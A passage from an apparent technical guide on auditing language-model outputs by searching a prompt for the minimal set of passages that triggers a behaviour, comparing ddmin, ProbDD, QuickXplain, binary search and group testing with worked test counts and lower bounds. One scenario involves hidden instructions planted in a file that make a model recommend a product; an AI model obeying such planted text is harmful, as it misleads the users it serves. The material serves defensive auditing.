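ddmin stops only when every block is a single unit and removing any one of them from the current set has given a "no". That is the definition of a 1-minimal trigger. The argument uses nothing about f, so with reliable tests the result is 1-minimal whether or not the behaviour is monotone.

A single pass of one-by-one removal has no such guarantee. Suppose sentence 1 of a file explains that BWC means body-worn camera, and sentence 2 mentions missing BWC footage. If only sentence 1 is removed, the model outputs a question about what BWC means and names no officer. A single pass therefore keeps sentence 1, then removes sentence 2, and never retries sentence 1, even though it is no longer needed. ddmin would remove sentence 1 because it retries the remaining units after every successful removal.

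Testing blocks on their own can also help when a behaviour is not monotone. In the earlier example, passage A gives the wrong date and passages B and C correct it. Removing passages one at a time stops with all three still in the input, but ddmin finds {A} as soon as it tests A alone.

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal but may not be subset-minimal. Suppose a file contains passages A1, B, A2 and C, in that order, and the wrong date comes from A1 and A2 together. Neither half of the file contains both, and no single passage triggers the answer. If removing any one passage also stops the answer, ddmin returns all four, although A1 and A2 alone are enough.

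Even for a monotone behaviour, the set ddmin returns may not be the smallest trigger. Suppose passages 3 and 6 together produce the false answer and passage 13 produces it alone. The first test, on passages 1 to 8, produces the false answer, so ddmin discards passage 13 with the rest of the second half. It ends with {3, 6}, but it would have ended with {13} if it had tested the second half first.

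### When ddmin saves tests

ddmin is fastest when one unit is responsible and every set containing that unit triggers the behaviour. Then one of the two halves always gives a "yes", and the search becomes a binary search with at most two tests per halving. Hildebrandt and Zeller give the bound as 2 log₂ n tests, which is 8 for 16 units and 40 for a million. In one of Zeller's experiments, a million random characters crashed a program that prepares graphics for plotters, and ddmin cut them to a single character in 24 tests.

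In the worst case, an input of n units takes n² + 3n tests, or 304 for 16 units. This happens when no test shrinks the input until the blocks are single units, and after that only removing the last unit works. Testing each block and its removal at every size takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2n tests, which is about 4n. The search then removes one unit per round until two are left, which takes 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n tests and brings the total to n² + 3n. The bound counts the tests of single units again in every round, so storing verdicts saves about half of the n² − n tests.

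This case cannot arise if the behaviour is monotone. The search would end with the first two units, and the first half of the input contains both, so by monotonicity that half would already have given a "yes" at the start.

Even when a behaviour is monotone, ddmin can need many tests if the trigger has many scattered units. If the false answer needed all eight odd-numbered passages of the 16, ddmin would take 93 tests, while one-by-one removal would still take 16. ddmin would use 26 tests on blocks of eight, four and two passages without removing anything, and another 16 to test each passage on its own. The remaining 51 would be attempts to remove single passages, because the search returns to the first passage after each success and tries removing the needed passages again.

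For small triggers, the number of tests ddmin saves depends on where the block boundaries fall. If passages 3 and 4 formed the trigger, ddmin would find them in 6 tests, because they stay in the same block until the blocks are single passages. It would need 23 tests if the trigger were passages 8 and 9, which are also neighbours but are separated by the first cut.

The extra tests needed when the trigger's units are far apart matter less in longer inputs. When the trigger is two units in opposite halves and n is a power of 2, ddmin takes two tests for the halves and then six to eight for each further halving of the block size. That makes 20 to 26 tests for 16 units, 32 to 42 for 64, and 56 to 74 for 1,024. Removing units one by one from the 1,024-unit input would take 1,024 tests.

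A large trigger takes many tests to minimise wherever its units lie in the input, because confirming that the result is 1-minimal takes one test per remaining unit. Zeller fed random characters to Flex, a tool that generates text scanners, and found that it crashed on any run of at least 2,121 characters without a line break or null character. ddmin reduced a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, but removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests. An auditor could have the same problem with a behaviour that depends on the length of the input, and should stop once most removals fail and the remaining input is still long.

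### Skipping tests and restarts

Researchers have developed the variants of ddmin mostly to shrink structured files, such as programs that crash compilers. The measured savings below come from that work and may differ for prompts. A language model can usually read a file with a passage missing, but a program with a piece missing often fails to compile, which wastes the test. The counts for the running example do apply to prompts, as long as the behaviour is as simple as the example assumes.

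If the behaviour is monotone and a set doesn't trigger it, none of that set's subsets will either. In the running example, the first two tests show that neither passages 1 to 8 nor passages 9 to 16 trigger the behaviour on their own. Every smaller block that ddmin later tests alone lies inside one of these halves, so the auditor can skip those 12 tests. The other 12 are enough to find passages 3 and 11.

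If the behaviour is not monotone, a skipped test might have given a "yes". *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) therefore estimates during the search how monotone the behaviour is. It compares the results that fit monotonicity against those that violate it, and turns the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1. When ddmin reaches a subset of a set that has already given a "no", the method skips the test with a probability equal to that confidence.

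Tao and Xue added this way of skipping tests to Chisel, a program reducer that learns which deletions are likely to work. The change cut processing time by 59.2 percent on average and made the final programs 6.7 percent smaller. An auditor who skips tests this way can restore the guarantee that no single unit can be removed by trying to remove each remaining unit at the end, and repeating this until no removal works.

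ddmin also spends tests on restarts, since it returns to the first block after each successful removal. Kumbhakern, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. DD*, show that 1-minimality requires restarts only at the level of single units. Their algorithm goes through the input once with blocks of half its length, once with blocks of a quarter, and so on, trying to remove each block one time. It then goes through the single units repeatedly until a pass removes nothing.

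This takes 16 tests in the running example, and 38 instead of 93 when the trigger consists of the odd-numbered passages. However, the algorithm does not test small blocks on their own, so it would keep all three passages in the wrong-date example.

Kumbhakern and colleagues attribute the quadratic worst case to causal chains. Deferring the restarts does not remove these chains. Suppose passage 1 can be removed only after passage 2, passage 2 only after passage 3, and so on to the end of the file. Each pass then removes only the last remaining passage, so n passages take about n²/2 tests. The sentence that defines BWC belongs to a chain of two passages. Ordinary prose probably contains few long chains, though a conversation in which each message replies to the previous one could come close to forming one.

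### Choosing blocks by probability

ddmin chooses its block sizes in a fixed order, whatever the earlier tests have shown. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced ProbDD, which gives every unit a probability p of belonging to the final result and uses these probabilities to decide what to remove next. If all units have the same p and the auditor tries to remove s of them, the attempt works with probability (1 − p)^s, assuming independence. The expected number of units removed is

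s(1 − p)^s,

and ProbDD chooses the s that makes this largest. For p = 0.2, blocks of four and blocks of five tie at about 1.64 units.

When a removal works, the units are gone. When it fails, at least one unit in the block matters, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of each to

p / (1 − (1 − p)^s).

If removing four units that each have probability 0.2 fails, ProbDD raises each unit's probability to 0.34. It tries removing the least probable units first and stops when every remaining unit has probability 1. A unit reaches probability 1 when removing it alone fails.

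In the running example, ProbDD starts each passage at a probability of 0.2 and chooses the smaller block when two sizes tie. It fails to remove passages 1 to 4, removes 5 to 8, fails to remove 9 to 12 and removes 13 to 16. The eight remaining passages each have a probability of 0.34, so the best block size is now two. Four tests on pairs leave passages 3, 4, 11 and 12, each at 0.60, and the best block size falls to one. Four tests on single passages finish the search, for a total of 12 tests.

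The starting probability matters more in a long file. At 0.2, ProbDD would go through 800 sentences in blocks of four or five, which takes at least 160 tests before it moves to smaller blocks. An auditor who expects about two relevant sentences should start near 2/800 = 0.0025, which gives blocks of about 400. Starting too low wastes fewer tests than starting too high, because each failure raises the probability by more than half, so the blocks soon shrink.

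*Counter-based delta debugging* (CDD) drops ProbDD's probabilities. *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024), which introduced CDD, finds that these probabilities act as counters of failed attempts. At the best block size, (1 − p)^s is close to 1/e, so each failure multiplies p by roughly 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 regardless of which units are in the block. The number of rounds therefore determines the next block size, which is about 63 percent of the previous one, so an auditor can list the sizes before the search begins.

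The developers compared the methods on 76 benchmarks of three kinds: C programs that expose compiler bugs, programs with unused features to remove, and XML files. CDD performed as well as ProbDD, even though it has no finer estimate of which units matter. This suggests that their advantage over ddmin comes from the schedule of block sizes and from not repeating removals.

Both methods lose the guarantee of 1-minimality because once removing a single unit has failed, they don't try it again, even if later removals have made that unit unnecessary, as with the definition of BWC. *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* reports that 76 of 6,871 runs, or 1.1 percent, gave a result that was not 1-minimal. This cannot happen when the behaviour is monotone, because if removing a unit from a set stops the behaviour, so does removing it from any smaller subset. An auditor who is unsure whether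 the behaviour is monotone can try removing each of the k remaining units once more, which adds only two tests in the running example.

The table compares the methods on the running example, with passages 3 and 11 as the trigger.

| Method | Tests | Passages sent | Result is always 1-minimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, single pass | 16 | 138 | monotone behaviours |
| ddmin | 24 | 104 | any behaviour |
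| ddmin, skipping subsets of a "no" | 12 | 76 | monotone behaviours |
| Dr. DD | 16 | 84 | any behaviour |
| ProbDD, starting at 0.2 | 12 | 66 | monotone behaviours |

If each test takes several calls, running 12 tests instead of 24 saves enough calls to matter. Binary search needs even fewer tests on this example, but it relies more heavily on monotonicity.

### Using the structure of the input

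All of these methods treat the input as a flat list of equal units. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *WDD*, point out that the units of a program differ greatly in length. In one compiler bug, ddmin split the input into blocks ranging from 5 to 8,752 tokens and treated them alike. A long block is more likely to contain something relevant, so trying to remove it usually fails. Their weighted version splits the list into blocks with similar numbers of tokens.

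On a C program with eight parts, five of which the crash required, ddmin took 30 tests and its weighted version took 26. ProbDD took 15 tests without weights and 11 with them. A single pass of one-by-one removal would have taken 8, fewer than any of these, because most of the parts were needed. Across 62 benchmarks in C and XML, weighting cut the time of one ddmin-based tool by 51 percent and of another by 7 percent. Case files also mix short notes with long statements, so an auditor can balance the blocks by token count without changing anything else in the search.

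*Hierarchical delta debugging* applies ddmin to one level of an input's tree structure at a time, starting at the top. *HDD* (Misherghi and Su, 2006) uses it on structured inputs such as the nested elements of an XML file. For a police file, the top level might be whole reports, followed by sections, paragraphs and sentences. ddmin first removes as many reports as it can, then works on the sections of the remaining reports, and continues downwards. This is the same idea as removing passages before sentences.

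The corresponding guarantee is 1-tree-minimality, which means that no single node of the tree, whether a report or a sentence, can be removed without losing the behaviour. One pass down the tree may not achieve this, because deleting a sentence can make a section elsewhere unnecessary. The auditor has to repeat passes from the top until a full one removes nothing.

For programs, the structure usually comes from a grammar, a formal description of the language. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, show how to infer enough of it from the failing input itself. They illustrate what structure adds with a 49-byte piece of C code that crashes a compiler whenever it contains a valid call to a function named trace:

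`int count = 0; if (count > 100) { trace(count); }`

The Dr. DD algorithm used 111 tests when it worked on single bytes, and stopped at 36 bytes. In 103 of those tests, the code did not compile. With whole words and symbols as units, it used 58 tests and stopped at 34 bytes. When it could also delete everything between matching brackets, or the two brackets without their contents, it used 47 tests and reached 25 bytes. Shortening the name "count" in both places at once took 15 more tests and left 17 bytes. Removing one byte at a time could not have done this, because the two spellings have to match.

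AutoDiDact finds the units by inserting text. It looks for a *neutral word*, usually a space, that stops the crash when inserted inside a unit but not when inserted between units. For example, a space in the middle of "trace" breaks the name, but a space after it makes no difference. As a control, the program also inserts a rare character such as "@" at the same place to check that the compiler isn't ignoring that part of the file.

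The program then looks for *delimiter pairs*, such as brackets or the start and end tags of XML. If adding both members of a pair preserves the crash and adding either one alone stops it, the two belong together. The program reduces the resulting tree from the top down. A wrong guess about the structure can waste tests or leave the result larger than necessary, but the result will still trigger the crash because the program tests every deletion.

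Kumbhakern and Gopinath ran AutoDiDact on 125 inputs from 18 families of formats, and it found a neutral word in 75 of them, including every text file. On these 75, it produced results that were 83 percent smaller on average than those of byte-level delta debugging and used 37 percent fewer tests, including the tests spent on inference. It reduced a C program of about 95 KiB that crashed the GCC compiler to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests. Byte-level delta debugging took 232,803 tests on the same program and stopped at 45,061 bytes, when it could not remove any single byte without losing the crash.

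A grammar still saves tests when one exists. On the 50 inputs that had one, hierarchical delta debugging needed roughly a quarter as many tests as AutoDiDact to reach results of about the same size. AutoDiDact's result is 1-minimal for the nodes of its tree but not for single bytes. A final pass over the bytes shrank 28 of the 75 results further and increased the number of tests by 11 percent.

The number of tests AutoDiDact needs is a serious obstacle to using it on prompts. On text files, the search for a neutral word alone took about 278 tests, and on inputs below 1 KiB AutoDiDact needed 1.79 times as many tests as the byte-level method. At five calls per test, an auditor would make about 1,400 calls before removing anything. AutoDiDact may also fail on prompts because it gives up when the control character makes no difference anywhere, and a language model can often read a word with a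 stray space or symbol in it.

An auditor working with prose knows where the sentences and paragraphs are and can build the tree by hand. Delimiter pairs are more useful for inputs such as logs, code or nested data, where deleting one bracket can make the whole file invalid. In a conversation, the auditor can also treat a question and its reply as a pair, and try removing both together after removing each one alone has failed.

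## Finding one needed unit at a time by binary search, and the limits of any search

Delta debugging starts with the full input and removes blocks until it can remove no more. An auditor can also build up the trigger one unit at a time. If the behaviour is monotone, binary search finds each unit of the trigger in about log₂ n tests for an input of n units, so irrelevant units add very few tests. Other results show how much any method could improve on this and which goals are infeasible.

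### Finding the unit that completes a trigger

The algorithm of Gupta and Manoj maintains a set of kept units, which is empty at first, and a list of candidates, which at first holds the whole input. It repeats these steps:

1. Add the candidates to the kept units in order, and use binary search to find the unit u whose addition first produces the behaviour.
2. Keep u and discard every candidate after it. The candidates before u stay on the list.
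3. Test the kept units by themselves. If they trigger the behaviour, stop and return them. Otherwise return to step 1.

Binary search works here because adding more units never removes a monotone behaviour once it has appeared. The unit u is needed in the input that ends with u but may not be needed in the full input, where later passages could repeat the same information.

In the running example, the search finds passage 11 first, because that passage completes the trigger.

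| Kept so far | Sets tested | Passage found |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1–8: no; 1–12: yes; 1–10: no; 1–11: yes | 11 |
| 11 | 11: no; 1–5 and 11: yes; 1–3 and 11: yes; 1–2 and 11: no | 3 |
| 3, 11 | 3 and 11: yes | none, search ends |

That makes 9 tests, compared with 24 for ddmin. The count excludes the full and empty inputs, which the auditor has already tested as controls. The 9 tests send 57 passages to the model, which would cost about 29 cents at Fable 5's list price.

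The final trigger is minimal because removing any unit u from it stops the behaviour. When the search found u, it had established that the units already kept, together with all the candidates before u, did not trigger the behaviour. Every unit it kept later came from those earlier candidates. The final trigger without u is therefore a subset of a set that did not trigger the behaviour, so by monotonicity it does not trigger it either. In the example, removing passage 11 leaves passage 3, which belongs to the failed set of passages 1 to 10, and removing passage 3 leaves passage 11, which belongs to the failed set of passages 1, 2 and 11. Since no single unit can be removed and the behaviour is monotone, the trigger is also subset-minimal.

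The cost follows from counting the rounds. Each round finds one unit of the trigger, so a trigger of k units takes k rounds. A round needs at most log₂ n tests for the binary search, rounded up, and one test of the kept units. The total is at most

k(log₂ n + 1).

The search takes 10 tests to find two passages out of 16, wherever the two passages lie. It takes 22 tests to find two sentences out of 800, whereas removing the sentences one by one takes 800. The auditor does not need to know k in advance, because the search stops by itself.

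If the behaviour is not monotone, the algorithm still returns a trigger, because it stops only after a test of the kept units gives a "yes". But some of those units may be unnecessary. Suppose a file first mentions missing BWC footage, then names the officer who used force, and explains in a closing note that BWC means body-worn camera. Given only the first two sentences, the model just asks what BWC means. Adding the note produces the behaviour, so the search keeps the note as a needed unit. It then finds the sentence about the officer and returns both, although that sentence alone is enough. Retrying single removals at the end, as with ProbDD, would remove the note.

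### The order of adding

The order in which the auditor adds units determines which trigger the search finds. Suppose again that passages 3 and 6 together produce the false answer and passage 13 produces it alone. Adding passages from the front returns {3, 6} after 8 tests, while adding them from the back returns {13} after 5. In both cases, the auditor sends the passages in each test to the model in document order.

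Putting suspicious units first helps because the search then discards most of the file after its first round, which makes later tests shorter and leaves fewer candidates. *Extracting MUCs from Constraint Networks* (Hemery, Lecoutre and colleagues, 2006) did this with nearly the same algorithm on a different problem. In one of its applications, a planner has to assign frequencies to radio links without interference. If no assignment works, the planner wants a minimal set of conflicting requirements. Adding requirements never resolves a conflict, so this problem is always monotone.

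Hemery and colleagues first ran their solver several times and counted how often it found each requirement violated. They dropped the requirements that the solver's proof did not use and sorted the rest by this count. On one problem with 4,094 requirements, 226 were left when the exact search began. An auditor could similarly rank sentences by their relevance to the question, but should not drop any sentence without testing it.

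Some behaviours are measured as a score, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100. Gupta and Manoj handle scores with two searches, the first for units that keep the score from falling below its original value and the second for units that keep it from rising above that value. When adding units never lowers the score, an audit needs only the first search, because no part of the file can score higher than the whole.

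### QuickXplain

Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004, also for handling conflicting requirements. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) describes how the method repeatedly divides a set to find a part that has a given monotone property and cannot be reduced further without losing that property.

QuickXplain splits the candidates into two halves. It holds the left half fixed in the input and reduces the right half to the units that are still necessary. It then holds only those units fixed and reduces the left half. It reduces each half by the same procedure, recursively, down to single units. Before reducing any group of units, it tests whether the fixed units trigger the behaviour without the group. If they do, it discards the whole group. It skips this test when the fixed units are already known not to trigger the behaviour.

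On the running example, QuickXplain first holds passages 1 to 8 fixed and works on passages 9 to 16:

- 1–8: no, so something in 9–16 is necessary.
- 1–12: yes, so 13–16 go.
- 1–10: no, so 11 or 12 is necessary.
- 1–11: yes, so 12 goes and 11 stays.
- 1–8 and 11: yes, so 9 and 10 go.

It then holds passage 11 fixed and reduces passages 1 to 8 in the same way. Passage 11 alone gives a "no", as do passages 1, 2 and 11 together. Passage 11 gives a "yes" with passages 1 to 4, with passages 1 to 3, and finally with just passage 3. The search takes 10 tests.

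*An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives QuickXplain's worst case as

2k log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests and its best case as log₂(n/k) + 2k. For two passages out of 16, these come to 16 and 7. Neighbouring trigger units are cheap to find because the search follows the same splits to reach them. In the worst case the units lie far apart, and each one needs its own series of splits.

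Comparing the two formulas shows that the bound for Gupta and Manoj's algorithm is lower than QuickXplain's when k is below √(2n), which is about 40 for a file of 800 sentences. For larger triggers, QuickXplain has the better bound. Hemery and colleagues similarly compared QuickXplain with their own method for a conflict of 8 requirements among about a million, and found a worst case of 288 tests for QuickXplain and 180 for theirs.

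When nearly every unit is needed, QuickXplain can take about two tests per unit, twice as many as one-by-one removal. The algorithm in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* (Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov, 2013) avoids this by removing one unit, then two, then four, doubling the block as long as the behaviour survives. When a removal fails, a binary search inside the failed block finds the first unit that has to stay. The algorithm keeps that unit, discards those before it in the block, and starts again with a block of one.

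The table compares the methods on the usual two-passage trigger and on a trigger of all eight odd-numbered passages, counting repeated sets once.

| Method | Tests for {3, 11} | Tests for the eight odd passages | Most tests for a monotone behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 16 | 16 | n |
| Gupta and Manoj | 9 | 31 | k(log₂ n + 1) |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 22 | 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k |
| Marques-Silva and colleagues | 12 | 23 | about 2k log₂(1 + n/k) |

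If half of the passages are needed, none of the faster methods beats removing them one at a time. Marques-Silva and colleagues saw this when they looked for contradictions in large logical formulas. QuickXplain was much slower than the best method that checks clauses individually, because most of the clauses that reached the search belonged to the minimal set. Their doubling method was faster than both. Part of the difference came from their solver, which outputs the clauses it used to derive a contradiction, so that one test can eliminate many others, whereas an auditor gets no comparable proof from a language model.

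An auditor who expects two or three relevant sentences in a long file should therefore use Gupta and Manoj's algorithm. If the first few rounds each discard only one or two units, the trigger is probably large, and switching to one-by-one removal for the remaining candidates will save tests.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies this kind of search to ordinary text. It uses QuickXplain to find small groups of claims that contradict each other, and the number of consistency checks for each group is proportional to k log n. Comparing all pairs would take 435 checks for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, and would still miss conflicts that only arise among three or more claims. An auditor who tests passages only in pairs would likewise miss a behaviour that needs three of them.

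### Why no method needs fewer than about k log n tests

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, prove that every method needs a number of tests at least proportional to k log n, as long as k is small compared with n. Their argument counts possible outcomes. A test has two results, so q tests can produce at most 2^q different sequences of results. A fixed method returns one answer for each sequence. If any set of k units could be the trigger, the method needs at least as many sequences as there are sets of k units, so

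2^q ≥ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. Sixteen passages form 120 pairs, and 2⁶ is only 64, so no method can guarantee to find every two-passage trigger in fewer than 7 tests. With 800 sentences there are 319,600 pairs, and the minimum is 19. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm needs at most 22, so there is little left to save.

This limit also applies to tests chosen at random. If a two-sentence trigger can be anywhere in 800 sentences, ten tests find it with a probability of at most 2¹⁰/319,600, or 0.3 percent. Accepting a less precise result helps somewhat, but an auditor who will accept a set of 40 sentences that contains the trigger still needs at least 9 tests.

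The argument assumes that every set of k units is equally plausible and that each output provides only a yes or a no. An auditor can sometimes improve on both assumptions. They may have good reason to suspect certain passages, and the output may contain other clues, such as a sentence quoted from the input.

Blanc and colleagues prove a much higher limit for methods in which each test after the full input differs by one unit from a set already tested. These methods need a number of tests proportional to n, even when the trigger is a single unit. After q tests, including the one on the full input, such a method can have removed at most q − 1 different units. If every result so far is a "yes", the tests give no evidence about the other units. With 80 tests on 800 sentences, the method finds a single responsible sentence with a probability of at most 10 percent. One-by-one removal is therefore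 about as good as any method of this kind, and doing better requires removing many units at once.

Blanc and colleagues' search for monotone functions takes a number of tests proportional to k⁸ log n. They left open the gap between k⁸ and k, which Gupta and Manoj's algorithm closed. In constraint solving, QuickXplain and the method of Hemery and colleagues already needed a number of tests of the same order as the lower limit.

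### Why the smallest trigger can be out of reach

Gupta and Manoj prove that finding the smallest trigger can take at least half as many tests as there are sets of k units, even if the behaviour is monotone.

Consider a file of 50 passages in which any six or more passages trigger the behaviour and any four or fewer do not. Only one set of five triggers it, and this hidden set is the smallest trigger. The behaviour is monotone, because adding passages to the hidden set gives six or more, which always trigger it. The auditor could predict the result of any test on a larger or smaller set, so those tests don't help find the hidden set. A failed test on five passages rules out only that set, so the auditor has to test sets of five one by one until one works.

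There are 2,118,760 such sets. In the worst case, an auditor needs at least 1,059,380 tests to have an even chance of finding the hidden one, which would take about four months at ten seconds per test. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm returns a minimal trigger from the same file after at most 42 tests. That trigger has six passages or, with luck, the hidden five, so the longer search would shorten it by at most one passage.

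The example is artificial, although a behaviour that depends mainly on the amount of text would resemble it. In other files the gap is larger but easier to close. Suppose the first 20 sentences of a file trigger a refusal only when all are present, while the file's last sentence triggers it alone. A search from the front returns the 20 sentences, although one would be enough. Testing each sentence alone would find the shorter trigger in at most 800 tests.

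More access to the model would not necessarily help. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, study how much computing time the problem takes for functions in general. They show that even finding an explanation roughly proportional in size to the smallest one is as hard as a class of problems thought to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is a worst-case result, and particular files may be much easier.

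### Certificates and behaviours that are not monotone

The theorems of Gupta and Manoj and of Blanc and colleagues are about *certificates*. For a full input that shows the behaviour, a set S of units is a certificate if the behaviour occurs whenever all units in S are present, whichever other units the auditor keeps. In symbols, f(T) = 1 for every set T that contains S. A trigger only has to produce the behaviour when all the other units are removed, so it only needs f(S) = 1.

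Every certificate is a trigger, and if the behaviour is monotone, every trigger is also a certificate. In that case, if one test shows that {3, 11} triggers the behaviour, then so do all 16,384 sets that contain both passages.

In the wrong-date example, {A} is a trigger but not a certificate, because adding passage B corrects the date. The only certificate is the whole input. An auditor who reports {A} can claim that passage A causes the wrong date by itself, but not that it will do so whatever other passages are in the file. Adding random sentences to a trigger, as Lin and colleagues did, is a spot check of this stronger claim.

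Without monotonicity, the number of tests needed to find a certificate grows exponentially with the certificate's size. Let k be the largest number of units that any result of f, yes or no, may need for its certificate. Blanc and colleagues show that the number of tests needed is at least proportional to 2^k + k log n, and that a number proportional to 2^k · k log n is enough.

In their proof, the model gives the false answer on every set of passages except those that match a secret list. The list specifies k passages and whether each must be present or absent. If passage 7 must be absent, then it is a certificate for the false answer, because no set that contains it can match the list. But the auditor learns nothing about the list until a test matches it, and a test matches a random list with probability 1 in 2^k. For k = 10 and 800 passages, an auditor who makes 100 tests and then has to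 name a passage that is a certificate succeeds with probability at most 0.11.

This limit does not apply to 1-minimal triggers. For any behaviour, ddmin finds one in at most n² + 3n tests, although that trigger may contain many unnecessary units.

Random examples are a poor substitute for chosen tests, even when the behaviour is monotone. Blanc and colleagues consider a learner that receives the results for random sets, each of which includes every unit with probability one half. If the behaviour needs k particular units, a random set contains all of them with probability 1/2^k. For k = 10, the learner would need about 1,000 sets on average to get the first "yes". Gupta and Manoj's algorithm finds ten units out of 1,024 in at most 110 tests, because it uses earlier results to choose each test. The disadvantage of random sets is small for k = 2, since a quarter of them contain both units.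 An auditor can also keep more of the file in each set. If each unit is kept with probability 0.9, a set contains all ten in 35 percent of cases, but the theorem, which assumes a probability of one half, no longer applies.

### What an auditor can promise

If the behaviour is monotone, an auditor can promise a minimal trigger and predict the maximum number of tests needed to find each of its sentences. For a file of 800 sentences, the maximum is 11 tests per trigger sentence, with as many calls per test as the noise requires. The total depends on k, the number of sentences in the trigger, which is unknown beforehand, so the auditor should agree on a limit. If the search reaches that limit, the kept sentences and the remaining candidates still form a trigger, though not a minimal one. When the search finishes, the auditor can report that the kept sentences are enough to cause the behaviour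 and that none of them can be left out.

The auditor should not promise to find the smallest trigger, but a few extra tests after the search can sometimes confirm that no smaller one exists. In the running example, a trigger smaller than {3, 11} would have to be a single passage. The search has already ruled out passages 1 to 10, which gave a "no" together, and passage 11, which gave a "no" alone. One more test, on passages 12 to 16 together, also gives a "no", so {3, 11} is a smallest trigger, confirmed after 10 tests.

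For a trigger of three sentences, the auditor would have to rule out every pair. With 800 sentences, that takes more than 150,000 tests in the worst case.

A "yes" on the discarded passages would have meant that the file contained a second trigger, separate from the one already found.

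## Finding several triggers with adaptive group testing

A file can contain several triggers, so deleting one may not stop the behaviour. *Group testing* methods find all the responsible items in a collection by testing them in groups. In the classical form, any one responsible item is enough to make its group test positive, as one infected sample is in pooled blood. A more general form also covers items that only have an effect together, such as passages 3 and 11.

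### When each trigger is a single unit

Suppose d of the n units each trigger the behaviour alone and the other units have no effect. For example, a file of 800 sentences may contain two hidden instructions, each of which is enough to make the model recommend a certain product. A test on a group gives a "yes" if the group contains at least one of the d units, and a "no" otherwise.

Dorfman's method for the army's blood samples has two stages. The auditor first divides the sentences into pools of g sentences and tests each pool. A "no" clears the whole pool. The auditor then tests every sentence in the remaining pools by itself. In the worst case, the d triggers all lie in different pools, and the total is

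n/g + dg

tests. The best pool size is g = √(n/d), which brings the total to 2√(nd), as Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett explain in *Group Testing* (2019). For two planted sentences among 800, the auditor tests 40 pools of 20 sentences and then 40 single sentences, which makes 80 tests.

Hwang's *generalised binary splitting*, published in 1972, needs far fewer. Teo and Scarlett describe it in a simple form:

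1. Divide the units into d groups of equal size.
2. Test a whole group. If the result is "no", discard the group and move on to the next.
3. If the result is "yes", test half of the group. A "yes" means that this half contains a trigger, and a "no" means that the other half does. Keep halving until one unit is left.
4. Record that unit as a trigger, remove it from the group, and return to step 2 with the rest of the group.

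Suppose for the moment that passages 5 and 14 of the 16 each cause the false answer alone and that no other passage matters.

| Group | Sets tested | Passage found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8: yes; 1–4: no; 5–6: yes; 5: yes | 5 |
| 1–8 without 5 | 1–4 and 6–8: no | none |
| 9–16 | 9–16: yes; 9–12: no; 13–14: yes; 13: no | 14 |
| 9–16 without 14 | 9–13, 15 and 16: no | none |

That makes 10 tests, while Dorfman's method with four pools of four takes 12. In the file of 800 sentences, binary splitting finds both planted sentences in at most 22 tests instead of 80.

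Dividing the input into groups before searching helps most when there are many triggers. With 50 planted sentences among 800, binary splitting takes at most 300 tests if the auditor starts with 50 groups, and up to 550 if the auditor searches the whole file again after each find. The auditor rarely knows the number of triggers in advance, but a wrong guess only adds tests. If more than about 37 percent of the units are triggers, no method that must identify them with certainty uses fewer tests than checking every unit individually, according to a proof that Aldridge and colleagues cite.

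### The fewest tests that can be enough

By the same counting argument as for a single trigger, T tests can only be enough if 2^T is at least C(n, d), the number of possible sets of d triggers. This number is a product of d fractions,

C(n, d) = n/d · (n − 1)/(d − 1) · … · (n − d + 1)/1,

and each fraction is at least n/d. The product is therefore at least (n/d)^d, and taking logarithms gives

T ≥ d log₂(n/d).

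For two triggers among 800 sentences, the bound is 17.3 tests, so binary splitting, which takes 22, leaves little room for improvement. In general, Hwang's method exceeds the bound by a number of tests proportional to d.

Errors raise the bound because an unreliable answer carries less information. Suppose each call gives the wrong answer with probability q, independently of the others. The *binary entropy*

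H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

measures in bits how uncertain it is whether a given answer is wrong. It is 0 when q is 0 and reaches 1 when q is one half, where the answers are pure chance. A call provides at most 1 − H(q) bits, so finding the triggers with a small risk of error takes at least about

d log₂(n/d) / (1 − H(q))

calls, as Chan, Che and colleagues prove in *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011). At an error rate of 10 percent, H(q) is 0.47 and the bound rises by a factor of about 1.9. The factor is 1.4 at an error rate of 5 percent and 3.6 at 20 percent.

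For the two planted sentences, the minimum at 10 percent is 33 calls. Binary splitting takes about 80 calls on average if the auditor repeats each call until one answer leads by three. Teo and Scarlett reduce this repetition by running a quick noisy binary search inside each group, then repeating tests many times only on the unit the search finds.

The minimum is not always attainable. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (Scarlett, 2018) proves a second lower limit, proportional to d log d. A test shows whether a unit is a trigger only if the group contains no other trigger. If the auditor runs few such tests for each unit, errors may make the auditor miss a trigger, and the risk grows with d. The second limit hardly matters for two or three triggers.

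### Where the classical model fails

The classical model fits an audit where any one of several units causes the behaviour, regardless of the rest of the input. Planted instructions can work this way, and so can individual words in a request that each cause a refusal.

It does not fit the original running example, where the model gives the false answer only when passages 3 and 11 are both present. If the auditor starts binary splitting with all 16 passages as one group, passages 1 to 8 give a "no", so the method looks for the trigger in passages 9 to 16. Passages 9 to 12 give a "no", as do passages 13 and 14 together and passage 15 alone. The method then reports passage 16 without testing it alone, although that passage has no effect. If the auditor starts with two groups of eight instead, both give a "no" and the method reports nothing.

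To protect against this, the auditor tests each reported unit alone and then tests all the cleared units together. If the cleared units give a "no" and the behaviour is monotone, every trigger contains at least one reported unit. Since each reported unit is a trigger by itself, there are no other minimal triggers. If the cleared units give a "yes", some of them form a trigger of two or more units.

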